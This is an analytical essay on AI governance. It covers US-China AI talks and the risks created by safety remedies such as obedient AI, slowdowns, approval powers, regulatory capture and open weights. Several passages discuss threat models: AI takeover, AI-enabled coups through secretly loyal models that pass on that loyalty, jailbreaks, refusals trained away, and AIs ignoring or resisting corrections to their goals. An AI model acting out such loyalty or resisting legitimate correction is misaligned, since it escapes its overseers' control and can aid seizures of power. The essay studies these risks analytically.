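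At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording and that countries could "discuss in-depth and seek consensus". This falls well short of accepting the American companies' calls for a slowdown, and the announced agreement contains none of the limits on speed or capability that Amodei and Altman want.

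In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had begun by establishing an AI dialogue with China. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

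The channel would be useful even if neither country slowed down. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might stop China from treating it as an attack. But the September document didn't specify which incidents would count or which agencies would run the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it.

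The early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan for a full agreement include such a channel and advance notice of large training runs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Advance notice would be a modest next step, since each side could check the notices against satellite images and electricity use without learning how the other's models work.

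## What the remedies themselves put at risk

An agreement that stopped a race between states would also give someone the power to decide who may build AI. Many safeguards have side effects like this because they work by giving someone more control, and that person may be dangerous too. A good way to find these effects is to assume a remedy works exactly as intended and ask what the worst person likely to control it could do with it.

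### Obedient AI and bad operators

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines whether aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task, creates a risk of its own. A misaligned AGI may take power from people because power is useful for almost any goal. But its operators may also want to take power, and an aligned AGI would do what they want. A would-be dictator needs an AI he can rely on, so preventing a takeover by AI could make a takeover by people easier.

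They don't think this conflict is inherent, because it depends on whose goals the AI serves. If it serves one company's directors, they can use it against everyone else. If it serves everyone whose interests count morally, there is nobody outside the group to harm. In practice, though, a technique that aligns an AI with everyone can usually align it with a few people instead. Here are the techniques they compare:

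| Technique | What it does | Who could turn it to bad ends |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people, or another AI, prefer | Anyone able to train the model further, including some customers |
| Representation engineering | Finds patterns in a model's internal calculations that go with traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them | Its developers, or anyone with the weights |
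| Robustness | Keeps a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile | Mainly a developer who has already given the model bad goals |

Representation engineering can make a model less honest as well as more honest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method of training models with AI feedback also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Robustness could make a bad goal harder to correct, though it looks like the safest remedy because it adds no new goals and helps a model withstand jailbreaks.

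It also matters whether an AI follows its operators when they change their minds. Suppose a democratic government aligns an AI with its goals and then cancels elections. If the alignment is dynamic, the AI adopts the government's new goals, whereas a statically aligned AI keeps the old ones and may be useless to the new dictator. But static alignment also has a drawback, because the AI will ignore honest corrections to its goals.

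Systems that follow instructions but refuse harmful ones are the main test of this argument. Early results support it, since GPT-3 usually followed harmful instructions after it was trained on human preferences. Later assistants learned to refuse, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this helps enough, because users keep finding jailbreaks and a little further training can remove the refusals. Most of their evidence comes from models of about GPT-4's generation. Anthropic's newer filters run on the company's own computers, so users can't train them away.

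A made-up calculation shows how much refusals could change. Let $a$ be how reliably an AI does what its operators want, from 0 to 1. Let $T$ be the risk of an AI takeover when $a = 0$. Let $M_u$ and $M_i$ be the risks of catastrophic misuse by users and by insiders when $a = 1$, and let $r$ be the share of the users' risk that refusals and filters remove. If only one kind of catastrophe can happen, the total risk is

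$$R = (1-a)\,T + a\left[(1-r)M_u + M_i\right].$$

With $T = 20\%$, $M_u = 20\%$ and $M_i = 10\%$, these are the results:

| Protection against misuse | Total risk when $a = 0.5$ | Total risk when $a = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 29% |
| Removes 80% of the risk from users | 17% | 14.6% |
| Also removes 80% of the risk from insiders | 13% | 7.4% |

Without refusals, better alignment raises the total risk in this example. Once refusals and filters remove more than half of the risk from users, better alignment lowers the total. A developer can therefore ease the conflict between alignment and preventing misuse by improving the model's refusals along with its obedience. But refusals do little about insiders, who can retrain the model or switch off its filters.

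Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare aligned AI with AI that has had no alignment at all, which would be too unpredictable for most criminals to use. That comparison probably overstates the danger of further alignment research. Companies will make models follow instructions anyway, because customers pay for it, and a criminal can check whether a piece of malware works. A dictator who wants an army of AI systems has to trust them for years in situations he can't test, so the most advanced alignment research may help him much more than it helps a criminal.

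An AI with a goal of resisting misuse might also resist its developers when they are right. Developers can require two people to approve a change, or keep the training team away from the filters. But they can't build an AI that accepts every honest correction and no dishonest one unless it can reliably tell the two apart.

### Restraint and concentrated power

An enforced slowdown can reduce the number of organisations that have advanced AI, and insiders are more dangerous when there are few such organisations. Three data centres are easier to inspect than 30, and a large company can afford lawyers and testers that a small one can't. Rival projects may also refuse to show their secrets to a shared inspector, and governments may then decide that merging the projects is simpler.

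Carlsmith thinks ordinary regulation doesn't have to go that far, because a national regulator can approve products while many companies still compete to make them. He worries more about a single project for all advanced AI, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, or about one country using AI-powered military dominance to make the others stop. In either case, nobody could enforce limits on the project or country in control.

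Racing, too, concentrates power if the winner gets far enough ahead. Carlsmith points out that a slowdown could give countries time to adapt their checks and balances to AI. Even a government that didn't believe in misalignment might join a slowdown to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy.

Having fewer AI developers reduces some risks, but it also leaves fewer developers able to resist if one's AI is used to seize power. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams usually took more care when they had fewer rivals. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of falling under the control of someone who would use its AI to seize power, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two developers and 40% with ten. But if it happens when there are only two, at most one other developer has comparable AI to resist with, compared with probably eight or nine when there are ten.

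Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a small group could seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups*:

- A leader replaces soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- Someone secretly trains a model to be loyal to them, and the model passes that loyalty on to the models it helps build.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

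Common safety measures can limit access to powerful capabilities to a few people. When Anthropic held Mythos back from general release for several months in 2026, it kept a dangerous capability away from criminals, but it also gave itself and anyone it chose to admit an advantage over the public. A company with worse aims could do a lot in that time, especially if the model also sped up its research.

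A rule can reduce this danger by restricting a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. Auditors, courts and legislators could also use models about as strong as the company's own to check its work. More people could then leak or misuse these models, so vetting would still matter.

### Rules that rivals can't afford

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's September proposals are an example, because they would burden new companies with duties only rich ones could meet. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, describes another motive AI companies could have for a slowdown. Most business customers don't use the newest models, so AI companies could make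 more money by selling what they have than by spending billions on training. A slowdown might also bring rules against open-weight and Chinese models, which undercut these companies' prices.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for Washington. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he objected to suspending competition law, to replacing product liability with an approval process, and to having evaluators police companies that aren't at the frontier. He thought the companies had good business reasons to slow down, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers want predictable products.

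He is right that either company can slow down alone. But he also suggested that they agree not to build superintelligence, and competition law may forbid such an agreement between competitors. Amodei's November plan meets two of the other objections. Under it, companies would remain liable for carelessness even if they followed every rule, and the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

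That exemption makes a large difference to small companies. Suppose complying with the rules costs \$50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns \$50 billion, but 25% for one that earns \$200 million, which would struggle to pay it. If the rules apply only once the smaller company starts a \$300 million training run, they add about a sixth to that expense, which is much less of a barrier than the cost of the chips. The charge of capture is therefore strongest against rules that cover every company, or that become expensive as soon as a newcomer threatens the leaders.

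Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that they would come from a safety movement closely tied to Anthropic's founders and investors. According to The American Conservative, METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture \$1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties don't show that anyone has changed a finding. But an evaluator with friends at one company could be too lenient with it or too harsh on its rivals, so a regulator should look for both.

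It is more useful to ask who would write the tests, choose the auditors and pay for them than to ask about Amodei's real motives, because nobody can settle what those are and a rule that benefits Anthropic may still be a good one. There are three kinds of protection against capture, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Divided authority.** Carlsmith suggests several independent oversight bodies, rules that expire unless renewed, and requirements to publish decisions. The bodies' combined error rates depend on the voting rule. Suppose each wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If two bodies must both approve, only 1% of dangerous models get through, but 19% of safe ones are blocked. If two votes out of three are enough, both error rates are 2.8%. The benefit shrinks if all three rely on the same company's test results,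 or if one politician appoints them all.

Outside auditors can publish facts that embarrass a leading company, as METR's account of the Hugging Face attack shows. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after its testers had said they couldn't judge its safety, so an auditor who can only publish may not change a decision. In the PYMNTS article, Chris Selland, who lectures on entrepreneurship, doubts that government regulators know enough. He prefers something like FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body would have expertise, but its largest members might dominate it, and Karpf questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all. FINRA itself answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it isn't a precedent for self-regulation without government oversight.

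A regulator could lower small developers' costs by running the required tests for free, publishing its methods and giving them time on shared computers. This is still a proposal, and it wouldn't help them buy the chips they need to train the most advanced models.

### Open weights

Publishing the weights of powerful models is a more direct way to keep a few companies from controlling AI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is getting AI to do what its designers intend, and the political problem is getting the people who control AI to use it for the common good. He was writing mainly about published code and research, but both problems also apply to weights.

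Published weights mostly help with the political problem. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer can't later withdraw the model or raise its price. Small companies can build products on it and compete with the developer. But Bostrom notes that if everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computing power gains the most influence. Only a government or a large company can run a million copies of a model, even if anyone with a few chips may be able to run one.

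Openness also lets outsiders work on the control problem. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get clearer feedback on abilities. Outsiders can help correct that bias. Many of the safety-tax experiments described earlier used open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, and far fewer people could have done that work without published weights.

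But openness makes the race closer. Bostrom describes a safety measure that takes six months to add once the rest of an AI works. If rivals have nearly the same system, a leader that spends those six months may lose its lead to someone less careful. The same applies if the safe version runs 100 times slower. Having many AI systems doesn't necessarily protect people either, because copies of one open model may all share a flaw.

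The security losses are harder to reverse. A company that finds a jailbreak for a model it hosts can fix it for every user, but it can't fix copies that people have downloaded or see how they use them. Users can also train away the refusals, so publishing the weights in the earlier calculation would move the risk from users back towards the first row of the table, where better alignment made matters worse.

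How much this matters depends partly on how far open models are behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues' 2025 estimate that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States is a rough guide, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The lag limits how long a company can protect people by keeping a model closed. In the earlier example of software flaws, it took 229 days to check a repair and install it on nine machines in ten. Suppose defenders get a new closed model and find the flaws on the first day, and attackers have to wait for an open model that is equally good:

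| Lag of open models | Position when attackers get an equivalent model |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Exposed for another 138 days |
| 6 months | Exposed for another 46 days |
| 12 months | Ready 136 days early |

A developer can keep some of the benefits of openness while reducing the danger. It can remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining, which is harder for users to undo than training the model to refuse. It can publish the weights only after defenders have had time to prepare. Or it can keep the weights private and let outside researchers study the model's internal calculations on the developer's computers. This preserves independent study but not private use, and the developer can still withdraw access. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

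He also describes a conflict over timing that no release policy removes. Publishing may do little harm while dangerous AI is far off, so a developer could publish openly at first and stop later. But if it can stop whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the most powerful systems. To prevent a monopoly, it would have to commit to sharing even when sharing is most dangerous.

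### Checking a proposal for side effects

This table lists the main remedies, the aims each one serves and the aims it harms. The last column gives the part of the harm that careful design can't remove.

| Remedy | Serves | Can harm | What reduces the harm | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI obey its operators | Control of AI | Protection from bad operators | Refusals, filters, approval by two people | Someone has the last word |
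| Limiting a strong model to vetted users | Protection from misuse | Equal access, checks on insiders | Limits on internal use, access for auditors | Some people have abilities that others lack |
| Approval before training or release | Caution | Competition, political freedom | Exemptions for small firms, appeals, several bodies | Whoever can block a dangerous model can block a safe one |
| A single international project | Caution, fewer races | Dispersed power | Shared control, expiry dates | One project has the strongest AI |
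| Publishing weights | Independent study, competition, privacy | Security, the option to pause | Filtered data, delayed release | Nobody can recall the copies |

Amodei's five legislative principles of 30 November are a useful test case. The risk assessments he proposes would do little harm beyond their expense, which small firms would avoid because the requirement covers only frontier companies. Embedding evaluators in those companies could compromise their independence. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing and paying the evaluators, and by moving them between companies every year or two.

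The power to block models is more dangerous. A president could use it to punish a company that had criticised him, or to keep a favoured company ahead. Published reasons, deadlines and appeals to a court would make abuse harder. They would also slow down an urgent block, so the law might allow a temporary one that expires after a few weeks. But the government could block internal use as well as release, so a company couldn't keep a dangerous model for itself.

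The capability thresholds would hold back the leader while others caught up. That would disperse power but also leave several companies with similar capabilities, which made races more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The regulator could reduce this danger by raising the thresholds in small steps, so that companies would gain less from passing each one first.

The waiting period has an unusual advantage. A company could still sell a new model during the wait, so instead of the developer having exclusive access, customers and outside researchers could get the model before the developer used it to move further ahead.

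But the waiting period is hard to combine with open weights. Once a company publishes a model, it can't stop a rival or a foreign government from using it for AI research the next day. The law would have to delay publication too, which would put off private use and independent study by two or three months. The law would also do nothing about foreign developers of open models. If the wait slowed the American leaders by two months, roughly Lifland's estimate for the arrival of fully automated AI research, and the foreign developers kept their pace, their six-month lag would shrink to four. In the software example, that would leave people exposed for about 107 days instead of 46, unless defenders used the slowdown to install repairs faster.
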